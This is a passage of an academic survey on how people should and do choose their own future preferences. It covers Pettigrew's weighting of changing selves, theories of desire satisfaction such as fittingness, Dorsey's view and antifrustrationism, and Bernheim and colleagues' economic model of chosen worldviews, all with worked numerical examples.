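Pettigrew proposes that a person should decide as if on behalf of a group, made up of their past, present and future selves. For each option, the person takes the utility that each self would assign to it, multiplies it by that self's weight and adds up the results:

U(a) = α₁U₁(a) + α₂U₂(a) + … + αₙUₙ(a),

where the weights α₁ to αₙ sum to 1. If the person is uncertain what will happen, they use their current probabilities to work out the expected value of this sum. They need not average their past and future beliefs in the same way, because their current beliefs should already take account of any relevant evidence. There is no similar reason for their current values to take account of their future ones.

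Pettigrew argues in the blog post *Choosing for Changing Selves I* that someone deciding whether to become a parent should give some weight to the values of their future selves, because the decision affects those selves. Past selves may also deserve some weight if they made sacrifices that put the person in their present position.

His main example, Aneri, is in much the same position as the recruit who dislikes conformity but would absorb the values of the police. Her other option is to become a conservation officer. He uses the following numbers for how her selves rate the two careers.

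| Career | Past self | Present self | Future self in that career |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police | 2 | 2 | 18 |
| Conservation | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Let w be the weight of Aneri's future self in the police. The police career is worth 2(1 − w) + 18w = 2 + 16w, and conservation is worth 6 whatever the weights, so she should join the police if w is greater than 1/4. On the earlier standpoint, only her present self counts, so w is 0 and she should choose conservation. On the later standpoint, only her future self counts, so w is 1 and she should join the police. With equal weights, the police career is worth about 7.3, and she should join.

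Pettigrew rejects a general rule of giving past, present and future selves equal weight because it would make it too easy to abandon one's values. Suppose Aneri lives under an oppressive government. She could oppose it and make things slightly better, which all three selves would rate 4. Or she could do nothing and learn to approve of it, which her past and present selves would rate 2 and her future self 10. The average is 4 for resisting and about 4.7 for giving in. Under equal weights, she should therefore come to value the oppression even though she could have reduced it.

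He therefore suggests giving more weight to selves who are closely connected to the present one by shared memories, beliefs and especially similar values. The future Aneri who approves of the government would then count for little, and a future Aneri who had merely become fonder of gardening would count for more. Similarity of values matters only on the question she is deciding, so a future self gains no weight by agreeing with her about situations that cannot arise.

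Pettigrew thinks this also prevents a fanatical future self from determining the decision. The more extreme its utilities, the further they are from the present self's, and the less weight it gets. But this works only if the weight falls quickly enough. Let d be the difference between Aneri's future and present ratings of police work. If her future self's weight is 1/(2 + d), the police career is worth 2 + d/(2 + d), which is always less than 3, so she never joins. If the weight is instead 1/(2 + √d), the career is worth about 4.7 when d is 16 and about 10.3 when d is 100, so she would join if her future self were enthusiastic enough about police work.

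The proposal also depends on the common scale that was hard to find. If Aneri's future self in the police used units twice as large, its 18 would become a 9, and she should join only if she gave that self a weight above 4/7, instead of above 1/4.

Some people would say that none of this is necessary, because Aneri's present preferences already include how much she cares about her future ones. This is right if utilities merely summarise her choices, because whatever weight she gives her future self will show up in what she chooses. Pettigrew answers that utilities measure how much people value things. Aneri can dislike conformity and still wonder how far that dislike should guide a decision that her future self will live with. He therefore separates what a self values from the utilities the person should use to decide, and uses the weighted sum to get from the first to the second.

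The main objection is that the weights almost entirely determine the result, yet the theory barely constrains them. Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, points out that rationality, on Pettigrew's account, requires only that the weights sum to 1. Aneri can therefore rationally choose either career, since some permitted weights would justify each. Burri thinks the theory is still useful for checking decisions, since a choice that no weights could justify should be reconsidered. But it offers little guidance to someone who hasn't yet decided.

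Pettigrew accepts that there are few strict requirements, and offers his remarks about connectedness as guidance on which weights are reasonable. Burri tests this guidance with two cases. In the published version of the book, Fernando can make a binding promise that 10% of his pension will go to effective charities. He wants to do this now, but knows that when he retires he will prefer to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew thinks Fernando should make the promise, because his present self has more weight than the distant self who wants the portraits.

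Burri then imagines Fernanda, who now wants the portraits but will want to give the money to charity when she retires. By the same reasoning, she should commit herself to the portraits. Burri thinks it at least reasonable that Fernanda should listen to her future self, because its values are morally better. If so, the verdict about Fernando may also have depended on the merits of charity and not on his closeness to his present self. The same doubt applies to the Russian count's story, where readers may side with the younger man because he wanted to give land to the peasants.

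Pettigrew's theory can accommodate this by giving more weight to better values. But Fernanda then needs to know which of her selves has the better values, and she can't learn this from how strongly each self holds its preferences or how similar the selves are to one another.

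## Theories on which easily satisfied preferences add little or nothing

Fernanda's decision would be easier if satisfying some preferences did more for a person than satisfying others. The argument for control assumes that it makes no difference what a satisfied preference is for. Without that premise, there may be a good reason for Faith to become an astronaut instead of taking the pill, and for everyone to stay out of the desire machine. But a theory that rejects the premise has to explain ordinary growth, as when someone tries a hobby at a friend's suggestion and comes to love it.

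### Giving fitting desires more weight

Fear of a bear is fitting because bears can hurt people, while fear of a moth is not. In *The Desire Machine*, Forrester argues that desires can be fitting or unfitting too. He thinks that wanting something involves seeing it as good, so a desire is fitting to the extent that its object really is desirable. The more fitting a desire is, the more its satisfaction adds to a person's well-being. If we ignore how strong desires are, well-being is

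W = f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ,

where each f is the fittingness of one satisfied desire.

Suppose someone outside the machine has 40 satisfied desires with an average fittingness of 0.8, for a total of 32. If the machine gave them 100 satisfied desires with an average of 0.2, the total would be 20, so they should stay out. Forrester expects the average to be low because a person in the machine wants every injustice that occurs and never wants anything to be different.

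However, the machine makes people want everything that happens, which is far more than 100 things. A million satisfied desires with an average fittingness of 0.001 would add up to 1,000. Some of these desires would be perfectly fitting, since children recover from illnesses every day and the person in the machine wants them to. Forrester allows that satisfying an unfitting desire may add something to a person's life. To ensure that people are better off outside the machine, he would need to give such desires no weight or negative weight, or limit how much many small satisfactions can add in total.

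On this theory, Faith should try to become an astronaut only if that is the more desirable career for her. If wanting to be an astronaut has a fittingness of 0.9 and wanting to be a pilot has 0.8, she should take the test. But if she had started out wanting to be a pilot, then with the same values she should take a pill that made her want to be an astronaut. Yu (2022), in *Hidden Desires*, reports Dale Dorsey's observation that it would seem wrong to be neutral between the test and the pill even if the two careers were equally good. Weighting by fittingness doesn't explain that judgement, because it gives no priority to what Faith already wants.

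The theory is also not purely subjectivist, because whether a desire is fitting does not depend on what the person actually wants. Forrester regards this as only a partial departure from subjectivism, since what is fitting to want can differ between agents. For example, it is fitting for his dog to want dog food, but not for him. Even so, someone could get what they want and gain little from it because their desires are not fitting.

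Forrester gives examples of the wrong things to desire but no general test for identifying them. People who agree with David Hume that no desire is mistaken in itself will also reject the comparison with fear and belief. They can say that a belief is supposed to match the world, whereas a desire is satisfied when the world comes to match it, so a mismatch is not a defect in the desire.

### Requiring desires to fit one another

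A subjectivist could instead require only that a person's desires be coherent, and accept changes that make them more coherent. Forrester lists several rules of coherence. People should not want contradictory or impossible things, and they should want the means to their ends. If they want each of two things, they should want both together, and they should not want something while wishing not to want it.

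A person who has been through the desire machine obeys all five rules. They want only what actually happens, and those things can all happen together, so they never want both a thing and its opposite, or anything impossible. They want every combination of events that occurs, including the means that brought each event about. They even want to have their new desires, because having them is also something that actually happens.

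The coherence theory therefore supports only the objection that these desires did not grow out of the person's old ones. But the rule against wanting the impossible also implies that people should drop hopeless wants, which they could do one at a time. If the agent in the drinks example learns that it can never have wine, it should stop wanting wine, as Descartes advised. Faith's ambition is not hopeless, so the rule gives her no reason either to drop it or to keep it.

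The most damaging of Forrester's three criticisms is that the coherence test applies only to changes, not to whole lives. It therefore implies that people should refuse the machine even though life inside it rates highly. He asks what, other than a person's own well-being, could make refusal prudent, especially for a subjectivist.

### Dorsey's two ambiguities

Dorsey thinks prudence and well-being can diverge in this way. Dietz (2023), in *Making desires satisfied, making satisfied desires*, and Yu explain how Dorsey uses this divergence to remove the indifference between getting what one wants and wanting what one has. On his account, the indifference arises from two ambiguities.

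One question is what is good for people when they get what they prefer. If Faith wants to be an astronaut and becomes one, the good might be having a satisfied preference, or it might be the object of the preference, which is being an astronaut. Dorsey holds that the good is the object.

The other ambiguity is about prudential reasons, meaning reasons that concern a person's own good. They might be reasons to reach the highest possible "welfare score", Dorsey's term for how well off someone is overall. Or they might be reasons to promote the particular things that are good for the person anyway, regardless of the action under consideration. Dorsey chooses the particular things. Both choices are necessary to favour the test over the pill:

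| What is good for Faith | Reasons to raise her welfare score | Reasons to promote what is already good for her |
|---|---|---|
| Having a satisfied preference | Tie | Tie |
| The object she prefers | Tie | Take the test |

If Faith chooses by her welfare score, becoming an astronaut ties with taking the pill and remaining a pilot, because her preference would be equally strong and equally well satisfied either way. The tie remains if the good is having a satisfied preference. That is already good for her before she chooses, but both options would supply it. The tie disappears only if the good is the object she now prefers and her reasons are to promote that object. Being an astronaut is then on her list of goods, and remaining a pilot is either lower down or not on it. Taking the pill would change the list without getting her anything on it.

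For the same reason, nobody has a prudential reason to enter the desire machine. Most people have a reason to stay out, because after entering it they would stop pursuing what they now want.

Yu objects that Dorsey's theory rules out too many changes, since it implies that there is never a prudential reason to change one's list of goods. Someone who loves Japanese food and has never tried Burmese food seems to have a reason to try Burmese food if they would come to love it much more. A person who dreams of being a violinist but has no musical talent seems to have a reason to start wanting to be an engineer if they would be happy and successful as one. And a man who badly wants to be taller would be much better off if he wanted to be the height he is.

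Dorsey could answer some of this by pointing to other things these people want. The diner probably wants delicious meals, whatever country they come from, and the would-be violinist wants to pay the rent. Even the short man may want to stop minding about his height. Yu's objection is strongest if the man doesn't want this but would still be better off accepting his height.

Dietz objects that Dorsey's theory can make it prudent to choose what makes a person worse off. Dorsey discusses a man who could train for Olympic-level sport, with mixed success, or take a pill that would make him want only to be competent at shuffleboard, which he could easily achieve. By Dorsey's account, the pill would give the man a higher welfare score, yet Dorsey thinks taking it would be a tragedy. Dietz agrees that it would be a tragedy, but takes this as evidence that the pill would make the man worse off. If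 so, the theory of well-being that gives the pill the higher score needs correcting.

Dorsey could stop using welfare scores and consider only reasons. But Dietz points out that Dorsey defines a prudential reason as one that concerns a person's well-being, and that it is hard to say what well-being is if nobody is ever well or badly off. Dietz suggests that the athlete may instead have a reason to be true to himself that has nothing to do with welfare. Enough satisfaction from the pill could outweigh such a reason.

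### Desires that the example leaves out

Yu thinks the standard theory can explain why Faith should refuse the pill, even if every satisfied desire counts. A real person in her position would have desires that Dorsey's description omits. She would probably want to keep an ambition that is central to who she is, and she might dislike the idea of using a drug to change her mind. Yu suggests that someone would be troubled to learn that a drug had made them love classical music, but not if they had come to love it because their friends kept playing it.

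Suppose Faith's desire to be an astronaut has a strength of 5, and her desire to keep that ambition has a strength of 3. If she becomes an astronaut, she satisfies both, for a total of 8. If she takes the pill instead, she gains and satisfies a desire of strength 5 to be a pilot but frustrates her desire to keep her ambition, for a total of 5 − 3 = 2.

The pill might also give Faith a new desire, of strength 3, to have lost her old ambition. The total would then be 5 − 3 + 3 = 5, which is less than 8. If the new desire had a strength of 6, the total would be 8, and she would have no prudential reason to prefer either option. Yu accepts this result but adds that self-respect might give Faith a reason to refuse the pill.

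Unlike Dorsey's conclusion, Yu's depends on how many new desires the pill creates. The desire machine creates so many satisfied desires that they could outweigh nearly any wish to stay out of it. Yu's approach explains why most people would hesitate to enter the machine, and why a child who wants chocolate ice cream might not care if someone made her want vanilla and gave her that instead. But it doesn't show that the machine would be bad for someone who entered it.

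### Counting only frustration

Christoph Fehige proposed a more drastic change in 1998. On his view, called antifrustrationism, a frustrated preference is bad for a person, but a satisfied preference is no better than no preference at all. In an example of Fehige's that Dietz quotes, someone paints the tree nearest the Sydney Opera House red and gives Kate a pill that makes her wish that the tree were red. Her wish comes true, but it is hard to believe that anyone has done her a favour.

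Peter Singer compares an unsatisfied preference to a debt. Satisfying it cancels the debt and leaves nothing over. If s₁ to sₘ are the strengths of a person's frustrated preferences, their well-being is

W = −(s₁ + s₂ + … + sₘ).

The highest possible value is 0, which a person reaches when no preference is frustrated.

This explains what is wrong with Parfit's addictive drug. Satisfying the new cravings does the victim no good, and having them frustrates the wish not to be an addict. It is also pointless to form a strong preference for the Amazon to have exactly as many fish as it does.

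But under antifrustrationism, deleting a frustrated want still makes a person better off. If the cellist wants an orchestra seat with a strength of 6 and can't get one, her score is −6. Getting a seat would raise it to 0, and so would losing the want. An agent with full control over its preferences can always reach 0, the highest possible score, by wanting nothing. A person in the desire machine also scores 0 because none of their desires are frustrated, but the new desires add nothing to the score.

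Under antifrustrationism, Faith has no reason to prefer the test, because she ends up with no frustrated ambition whether she passes it or takes the pill. If she has a 5% chance of failing, and failure would leave her with frustration of strength 7, her expected score from the test is 0.05 × −7 = −0.35. The pill scores 0, so on this view she should take it.

If she wants to keep her ambition, as Yu says she does, the pill scores −3 instead. Even an extremely strong new desire to have lost the ambition could not make up for that, because satisfying it would add nothing. In this respect, antifrustrationism protects people against tampering better than the standard theory does. But the protection is only as strong as the original desire. On this theory, someone who faced a lifetime of frustration worth −30 should still accept a machine that frustrated only that desire.

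The view's main weakness is its pessimism. Dietz points out that if the view is true, a life in which a person gets everything they want is no better for them than never having been born, and a life with even one frustrated desire is worse. Fehige accepted this.

Tully argues in *Depression and the Problem of Absent Desires* (2017) that very severe depression can leave people with no desires at all. Their lives are going extremely badly, but none of their desires are frustrated. This is a problem for desire theories in general, and especially for antifrustrationism, which implies that these people are as well off as anyone can be.

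In *Absent Desires*, Handfield (2011) proposes that having a satisfied desire and not having the desire are incommensurate, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. Adding £10 to one of two equally good options should make it the better one, but if the options are incommensurate, it may not. Faith would have one satisfied desire and lack another whichever option she chose, so on this view she might have no ranking of the two, even if the pill came with a small payment. The view avoids treating the absence of a desire as equal to its satisfaction, but it gives her little help in deciding.

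### The pill offered to Arneson

Richard Arneson imagined a case in which he is married to Sam, committed to his family and friends, and devoted to philosophy and mountain biking. He is then offered a pill that would instantly replace all his desires with desires for casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television. Over his lifetime, his desires would be better satisfied if he took the pill.

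The reason he should refuse may not be only that the new life sounds so poor. Suppose the pill instead gave him a passion for reading about science, for which he would happily leave Sam, his friends and his career. Many people would still think he should refuse if he now loves Sam and wants to go on doing so. Forrester's weights would not help much here, because wanting to understand the world is about as fitting as a desire can be.

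On a preference-affecting view, creating a new preference and satisfying it adds no value, which explains the refusal. Brian Barry suggested this in 1989, in reply to Rawls's complaint that people who care only about satisfaction must be ready to abandon their attachments. As Dietz recounts, Barry thought that satisfying the wants people actually have is what matters. Someone who agrees is "in favor of making desires satisfied, but neutral about making satisfied desires". *Conditional interests, asymmetries and EA priorities*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, supports this neutrality on the grounds that an interest is a reason to satisfy it, not a reason to create it.

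Suppose Arneson's current life would satisfy his existing desires to a total of 60. If he took the pill, the total would be 10 for his existing desires and 90 for his new ones. Taking it would therefore be better for him if every satisfied desire counts (100 against 60), but worse if only his existing desires count (10 against 60). Counting only existing desires also implies that Faith should take the test, and that people should stay out of the desire machine unless it would serve something they already want.

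Dietz thinks this fits the spirit of subjectivism better than the standard theory does. If new satisfied desires benefit people whether or not they want to have them, then satisfaction is a good that people should accumulate regardless of what they care about, rather like knowledge or pleasure on theories that value them for their own sake. But Arneson cares about Sam, not about having many satisfied desires.

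Antifrustrationism is one preference-affecting view. The idea that existing desires have a special claim doesn't require its pessimism, but is surprisingly difficult to state without it. In an example from Dietz, someone hypnotises a woman into wanting a copy of *The Song of Roland*. The hypnosis seems to do her no good, but once she wants the book, getting it does seem to benefit her. If a bystander knows in advance that the hypnosis will happen and can't prevent it, ordering the book for her seems kind. So the desire has to count for some purposes but not for others.

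A theory could exclude it by ignoring desires with the wrong kind of cause, such as hypnosis or an infomercial. But then the book would not benefit her even once she wanted it. And if desires with acceptable causes still count, a person could gain without limit by acquiring more of them. Arneson could turn down the pill and still have a reason to let a patient friend talk him out of loving Sam.

Another way is to count only desires that the person has now. Arneson should then refuse the pill, but a young man who cares nothing about his old age would have no reason to save for it, even if he knew that he would want the money later. Also, until the hypnotised woman starts to want the book, it would be false that the book will benefit her.

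Counting only the desires people actually have, as Barry's wording suggests, has stranger results. If the hypnotist gives the woman a desire for the book and then gives her the book, it benefits her by satisfying her actual desire. But on this view, that desire also determines how well off she would have been without the hypnosis. Creating the desire therefore made her no better off, but only because the book would have benefited her just as much if he had simply handed it to her, even though she would not have wanted it.

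Dietz suggests that someone deciding whether to create a desire should not count it, but that everyone else should, and so should that person once the decision is past. While Arneson is considering the pill, he should ignore the desires it would give him. If he takes it, his friends have a reason to buy him a better television. In the case of the book, the hypnotist should see no benefit in creating the desire, but the bystander should see a benefit in satisfying it.

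Dietz thinks this comes closest to capturing the view, but he does not endorse it. It would make how well off a person is depend on who is asking and when. Suppose a surgeon is about to give Arneson the new desires by force. On this view, the surgeon should not regard them as a benefit, because he is deciding whether to create them. But Arneson can't stop the operation, so he should regard it as good for him. That is a bad result for a view meant to respect people's existing attachments.

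### Leaving room for growth

Preference-affecting views also have trouble accounting for ordinary personal growth. The philosopher Chris Heathwood points out that introducing a friend to a hobby they will love seems to benefit them. A defender can reply that the friend already wanted to enjoy their weekends, or already had a disposition to enjoy the hobby. This reply works for many hobbies, but it is less convincing for Dietz's example of a carefree teenager with no significant desires about the distant future. An early death would seem to be a great loss to the teenager, even though most of the desires that a longer life would satisfy do not exist yet.

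A compromise is to count satisfied new desires at a fraction k of their full value. Arneson's pill is then worth 10 + 90k, so he should refuse it if k is less than 5/9. If both careers offer Faith equal satisfaction, she should choose the test for any k below 1. The friend's new hobby still adds some value if k is greater than 0.

The table compares how the theories apply to the three cases. The entries for Faith apply if she is certain to pass the test and would be equally satisfied in either career.

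| Theory | Faith | Desire machine | A new hobby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting desires count more | Depends on which career is more desirable | Blocked only if unfitting desires count for little enough in total | Good if the hobby is worthwhile |
| Changes must add coherence | No clear preference | Blocks sudden entry, but rates life inside highly | Allowed if it fits her other desires |
| Dorsey's theory | Test | Blocked | No reason to acquire the taste for its own sake |
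| Yu's hidden desires | Test, if she wants to keep her ambition | Not reliably blocked | Good |
| Antifrustrationism | Tie, unless she wants to keep her ambition | Approved if it removes more frustration than it causes | Neutral |
| Only present desires count | Test | Blocked unless it serves present desires | Good only if it serves present desires |
| New desires count at a fraction | Test | Blocked unless the gain is large enough | Good |

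Giving credit for growth makes it hard to deny that a person would be better off in the machine. If every new satisfied desire adds at least some fixed amount, however small, and the total has no limit, then enough new desires will outweigh anything a person could lose. Limiting the total would solve this. If new desires could add at most 20, for example, a hobby could still add 3, but no pill could compensate Arneson for losing 50 in existing satisfactions. Someone with less than 20 to lose might still do better in the machine, but this is easier to accept if their life has little in it that they care about.

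## A model of people who partly choose their preferences

People more often lean further towards an outlook they already partly hold than have their wants replaced all at once, as a pill or desire machine would do. *A Theory of Chosen Preferences* (Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues, 2021) presents an economic model of people who can make this gradual kind of change deliberately. In the model, how far they shift depends on how much weight they give their present outlook when judging the life that would follow.

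### What the person chooses

A worldview, in this model, is a way of judging experiences, and a pure worldview gives each action a fixed utility. People can also hold mixtures. Suppose the cellist is torn between a teacher's outlook and a performer's. If a is the weight of the teacher's outlook, she rates an action x at

U(a, x) = a × (the teacher's rating of x) + (1 − a) × (the performer's rating of x).

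In each period she chooses what to do now and which worldview to have next. She can pick any mixture, and changing costs nothing. But she can't choose her later actions directly, because her later self will do whatever its own worldview ranks highest. Let z(a′) be the action she would take with worldview a′. If her worldview is now a, she gives a move to a′ the score

(1 − λ)U(a′, z(a′)) + λU(a, z(a′)).

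Both terms measure the value of the same future action, one by the worldview she would have then and the other by the worldview she has now. Bernheim and colleagues call the trait that sets these weights mindset flexibility, and a higher λ means less of it. At λ = 0 she judges the change entirely by her later worldview, and at λ = 1 entirely by her current one. The full model adds up the scores of all future periods, each counting δ times as much as the one before.

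The weights resemble those Pettigrew gives to present and future selves, but here they help predict what people will do, whereas Pettigrew asked what they should do. Mindset flexibility also differs from control over preferences. A flexible cellist and an inflexible one can adopt exactly the same worldviews, and they differ only in how they judge the results.

### Teaching or auditioning

Suppose teaching is worth 10 on the teacher's outlook and 0 on the performer's, while auditioning is worth 0 on the teacher's outlook and 6 on the performer's. If the cellist gives weight a to the teacher's outlook and 1 − a to the performer's, teaching is worth 10a to her and auditioning is worth 6(1 − a). If a is now 0.2, she rates teaching at 2 and auditioning at 4.8, so she auditions.

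If she becomes wholly a teacher (a′ = 1), she will teach, and the score is 10(1 − λ) + 2λ = 10 − 8λ. If she becomes wholly a performer (a′ = 0), she will audition, and the score is 6(1 − λ) + 4.8λ = 6 − 1.2λ. Becoming a teacher scores higher if λ is below 4/6.8, or about 0.59.

| λ | Score for becoming a teacher | Score for becoming a performer | What she does next | Her rating of it then | Her rating of it now |
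|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 | Teaches | 10 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 5.4 | Teaches | 10 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 3.6 | 5.04 | Auditions | 6 | 4.8 |
| 1 | 2 | 4.8 | Auditions | At least 4.8 if she keeps her worldview or becomes more of a performer | 4.8 |

At λ = 1, she uses her present worldview to score each worldview only by what it would have her do. Every worldview that would have her audition gets the same score, so she has no reason to change. A real cellist might hate the idea of becoming someone who gave up on orchestras, but the formula leaves out such second-order preferences about what she will be like.

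As long as λ is below 1, no mixture does better than both extremes. If she is going to teach, she is better off loving teaching, since that raises the first term without changing the second. The same is true of auditioning. In the online appendix, Bernheim and colleagues prove that with two actions and two worldviews, where each worldview gives the higher rating to its own favourite action, the person moves to a pure worldview in one period and stays there. Which worldview she moves to depends on whether a is above or below a threshold, which in this example is 0.625 − 0.25/λ.

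If λ is 0.8, the threshold is 0.3125. Two cellists with weights of 0.30 and 0.32 on the teacher's outlook both audition this year, and an observer couldn't tell them apart. A year later, the cellist below the threshold is wholly a performer and the one above it is wholly a teacher.

Pure worldviews can also be hard to leave. A cellist who is wholly a performer rates auditioning at 6 and teaching at 0, so becoming a teacher appeals to her only if 10(1 − λ) is more than 6, meaning λ is below 0.4. Above that, she remains a performer for life, although changing her outlook carries no penalty and a teacher's outlook would bring her 10 in every period. Bernheim and colleagues prove a general version for any number of worldviews. If people with a pure worldview have a single favourite action and rate it more highly than people with any other worldview do, those who are sufficiently inflexible never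 leave that worldview.

### Why some people change slowly

People change more slowly when one of two worldviews would make them happier whatever they did. Bernheim and colleagues say that this worldview "happiness-dominates" the other.

A monk with a severe outlook values staying in the monastery at 4 and leaving at 0. With an easygoing outlook, he would value staying at 10 and leaving at 12. He would enjoy the monastery much more if he relaxed, but if he relaxed completely he would leave, which he now thinks would be a disaster.

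Let λ be 0.8 and δ be 0.5. The formulas in the appendix then give this path:

| Year | Weight of the severe outlook | What he does | His rating at the time | Rating by his original outlook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Stays | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 2/3 | Stays | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | 7/12 | Stays | 6.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 1/2 | Stays | 7 | 4 |
| 4 | 1/3 | Stays | 8 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | Leaves | 12 | 0 |

In year 0, the monk would most like to reduce the weight of the severe outlook to 1/3 and stop there. He would still stay in the monastery, and each year would score 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.8. But once the weight was 1/3, he would reduce it further. By his new preferences, relaxing completely and leaving would score 0.2 × 12 + 0.8 × 8 = 8.8, while staying as he was would score 8.

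The monk foresees this in year 0. If he went straight to 1/3, he would be gone from the monastery the year after, and his total score would be 7.2. Going first to 2/3 keeps him there longer and raises the total to 8.7. He therefore changes gradually, even though there is no penalty for changing all at once, because each self limits how far it relaxes based on what the next self will do.

A naive monk, who expected to keep whatever outlook he chose, would shift his outlook to 1/3 in year 1 and leave in year 2. A more flexible monk, with λ below 0.5, would knowingly relax completely and leave in year 1.

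Bernheim and colleagues then also let people with such outlooks choose how flexible they will be in the next period. Whenever the monk picks an outlook he would strictly prefer to keep, he also makes himself as inflexible as possible, because a more flexible future self would be more willing to give up what he now values.

Other people's lives can also make a change gradual. In another version of the model, a person's utility includes θ times their rating of a particular action, whether or not they take it. This might describe a cellist whose sister teaches, and who judges her sister's life by the same outlook as her own. The teacher's outlook then adds 10θ to the cellist's utility whatever she does, so if θ is above 0.6, it makes her happier than the performer's outlook would, even if she keeps auditioning. If she is also inflexible enough, she may come to admire teaching some time before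 she takes it up.

### Temporary restrictions with lasting effects

The model predicts that a temporary ban can change behaviour permanently. The cellist with a weight of 0.2 on the teacher's outlook and a λ of 0.5 would normally become a teacher. Suppose her visa forbids her to teach for some years. If she becomes wholly a performer now, she scores 5.4 in every period. If she wants to teach after the ban, she has to keep a weight of at least 0.125 on the teacher's outlook during it, which makes her enjoy her auditions less. She then scores at most 5.025 in each period of the ban and 6 afterwards.

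With δ at 0.9, a ban covering the next ten periods is long enough to make her a performer at once. When it ends, she has no wish to teach. A tax or subsidy has the same effect if it is large enough to determine what she does regardless of her outlook.

People adapt more cautiously when they don't know how long a restriction will last. Bernheim and colleagues consider a person who must take one action until a rule is lifted, where the chance of it being lifted is the same in every period. The person may come to like the required action in steps. If the rule ends early, they return to their old outlook and behaviour, but if it lasts long enough, they keep the new ones. An inflexible performer who had to teach because every orchestra had closed could go back to performing or stay in teaching, depending on when the orchestras reopened.

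These predictions are specific, but they depend on worldviews that nobody observes directly, so Stigler and Becker's complaint that changing tastes can explain anything still partly applies. Boissonnet, Ghersengorin and Gleyze (2020) address this problem with a related model in *Revealed Deliberate Preference Change*. When an attribute of the options becomes salient, such as whether a job candidate has experience, their decision maker chooses whether to let it count. They set out the patterns of choice that would falsify the model, so an economist could in principle test it using only records of what people chose.

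### Large gambles

Flexibility also affects how people take risks. In a simple case of the model, a person with money x has utility 2θ√x − θ²/2, where θ is a taste for spending that they can change at a fixed cost. A stronger taste makes money more enjoyable but also lowers utility directly, through the term θ²/2. The best taste for a given x is θ = 2√x, which gives utility 2x.

Suppose a person has 4 and the taste that suits it, and is offered an even chance of ending up with 1 or 9. If they can't change their taste, the gamble is worth the same to them as the 4 they already have. If their taste is fully flexible and they lose almost nothing by changing it, the gamble is worth as much as 5, its average payout, because they would learn to enjoy spending if they won and to live simply if they lost.

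Bernheim and colleagues prove that people with more flexible preferences are less averse to risk when every outcome is far enough from what they are used to. When the stakes are small, adjusting their preferences isn't worthwhile, so people choose according to the preferences they already have, and flexibility makes no difference.

### People who stay undecided

In most of these examples, a person who is free to choose ends up with a pure worldview. Bernheim and colleagues conjectured that this is true of inflexible people in general. Liu (2026), in *Persistent mixed worldviews in the theory of chosen preferences*, disproved the conjecture using an example with only three actions.

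A political example fits Liu's numbers. A woman is divided equally between the outlooks of two parties, and can campaign for either or stay at home. Under each party's outlook, campaigning for that party is worth 1, campaigning for its rival is worth −3, and staying at home is worth 0.

With her mixed outlook, the woman rates either campaign at −1, so she stays at home. If she became fully committed to one party, she would campaign for it and rate campaigning at 1. The score for converting is therefore (1 − λ) × 1 + λ × (−1) = 1 − 2λ, compared with 0 for staying at home. If λ is below 1/2, she converts in one period. If it is above 1/2, she stays at home for ever, although conversion is free and would be permanent. Any milder change that led her to campaign would score even less.

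She doesn't have to be perfectly balanced for this to happen. If λ is 2/3, anyone whose weight on each party's outlook is below 5/8 stays at home permanently. Being divided among more parties makes it easier to remain undecided. Liu shows that with n equally weighted outlooks, each rating its rivals' campaigns at −M, people remain undecided when λ is above

n / ((n − 1)(1 + M)).

With M = 3, this threshold is 0.5 for two parties, 0.375 for three and about 0.28 for ten.

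The result requires both outlooks to rate staying at home equally. Liu proved that if each possible action has one pure worldview that rates it higher than every other pure worldview does, the person always eventually approaches a pure worldview, however flexible they are, as long as λ is strictly between 0 and 1. The proof assumes that the person follows a stable rule for choosing worldviews, one that no later self has a reason to break, but such a rule does not always exist.

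Exact ties between outlooks must be rare, but that may not rescue the conjecture in practice, because a near tie can also keep the woman undecided for a long time. Suppose that λ is 0.8 and δ is 0.9, and that breaking the tie changes none of the ratings by more than 0.001. If she never chooses at random, she still stays at home for at least 33 more periods, and if a period is a year, she could well die before she decides.

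### Whether flexible people are better off

In the examples of the cellist, the monk and the woman divided between parties, the more flexible person reaches a higher utility or reaches it sooner. This is clearest when people are fully flexible. Liu shows that when λ is 0, people get the highest utility that any worldview assigns to any action after just one period. This is the same argument as the one for control over preferences, except that people can choose only mixtures of the available worldviews.

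The ranking reverses if we judge the outcomes by each person's original preferences. The flexible cellist does something she used to rate at 2, while the inflexible one does something she used to rate at 4.8. The flexible campaigner does what she used to rate at −1, and the monk does best if he never leaves. The value of λ describes which standpoint a person takes but doesn't show which one is right.

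Bernheim and colleagues treat welfare as a separate question, and their propositions about behaviour don't rank flexible people above inflexible ones. Liu finds that when people can choose their worldview, the discounted average of the utility they go on to experience never falls as they change. The monk's rise from 4 to 12 is an example. But each year's utility comes from the outlook he has that year, and Liu says the result doesn't show which of two policies would be better for people if the policies gave them different preferences.

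The model also has to assume that the ratings are on a common scale. Suppose we add 5 to everything the performer's outlook rates, so that auditioning is worth 11 on that outlook and teaching 5. No cellist would act differently today, whatever her mixture of outlooks. But becoming a teacher now scores 10 − 4λ and becoming a performer 11 − 2.2λ, so the cellist with a weight of 0.2 on the teacher's outlook becomes a performer at every level of flexibility. The choice of zero point affects behaviour in this model because people compare levels of utility when they choose an outlook.

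### Paying to become more patient

Apart from the fixed cost of changing one's taste for spending, people in these examples give up nothing to change their preferences. Most people care less about a pleasure the further off it is, and economists usually take the size of this discount as given. An older model by Becker and Mulligan (1997) instead assumes that people can reduce it, but only by using effort and resources. Becker and Mulligan studied how wealth, mortality, addiction and uncertainty affect how patient people become. They thought that most of the evidence on saving, consumption and inequality was consistent with their approach.

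A simple example, with numbers that are not from the paper, shows how the sacrifice needed to become more patient limits the change. Suppose a man gives next year's utility a weight of 0.8, and could raise this to 0.9 by giving up 1 unit of utility now, perhaps by spending his evenings with elderly relatives to get a clearer idea of old age. If he expects a utility of 20 next year, its weighted value rises from 16 to 18, so he gains 1 overall. If he expects only 5, the weighted value rises from 4 to 4.5, which is less than the 1 unit he gives up. The sacrifice is also not worthwhile if he expects 20 but has only a 40% chance of surviving the year, because the expected gain is then 0.8. People therefore have more reason to become patient when they expect more utility in the future and are more likely to live to enjoy it.

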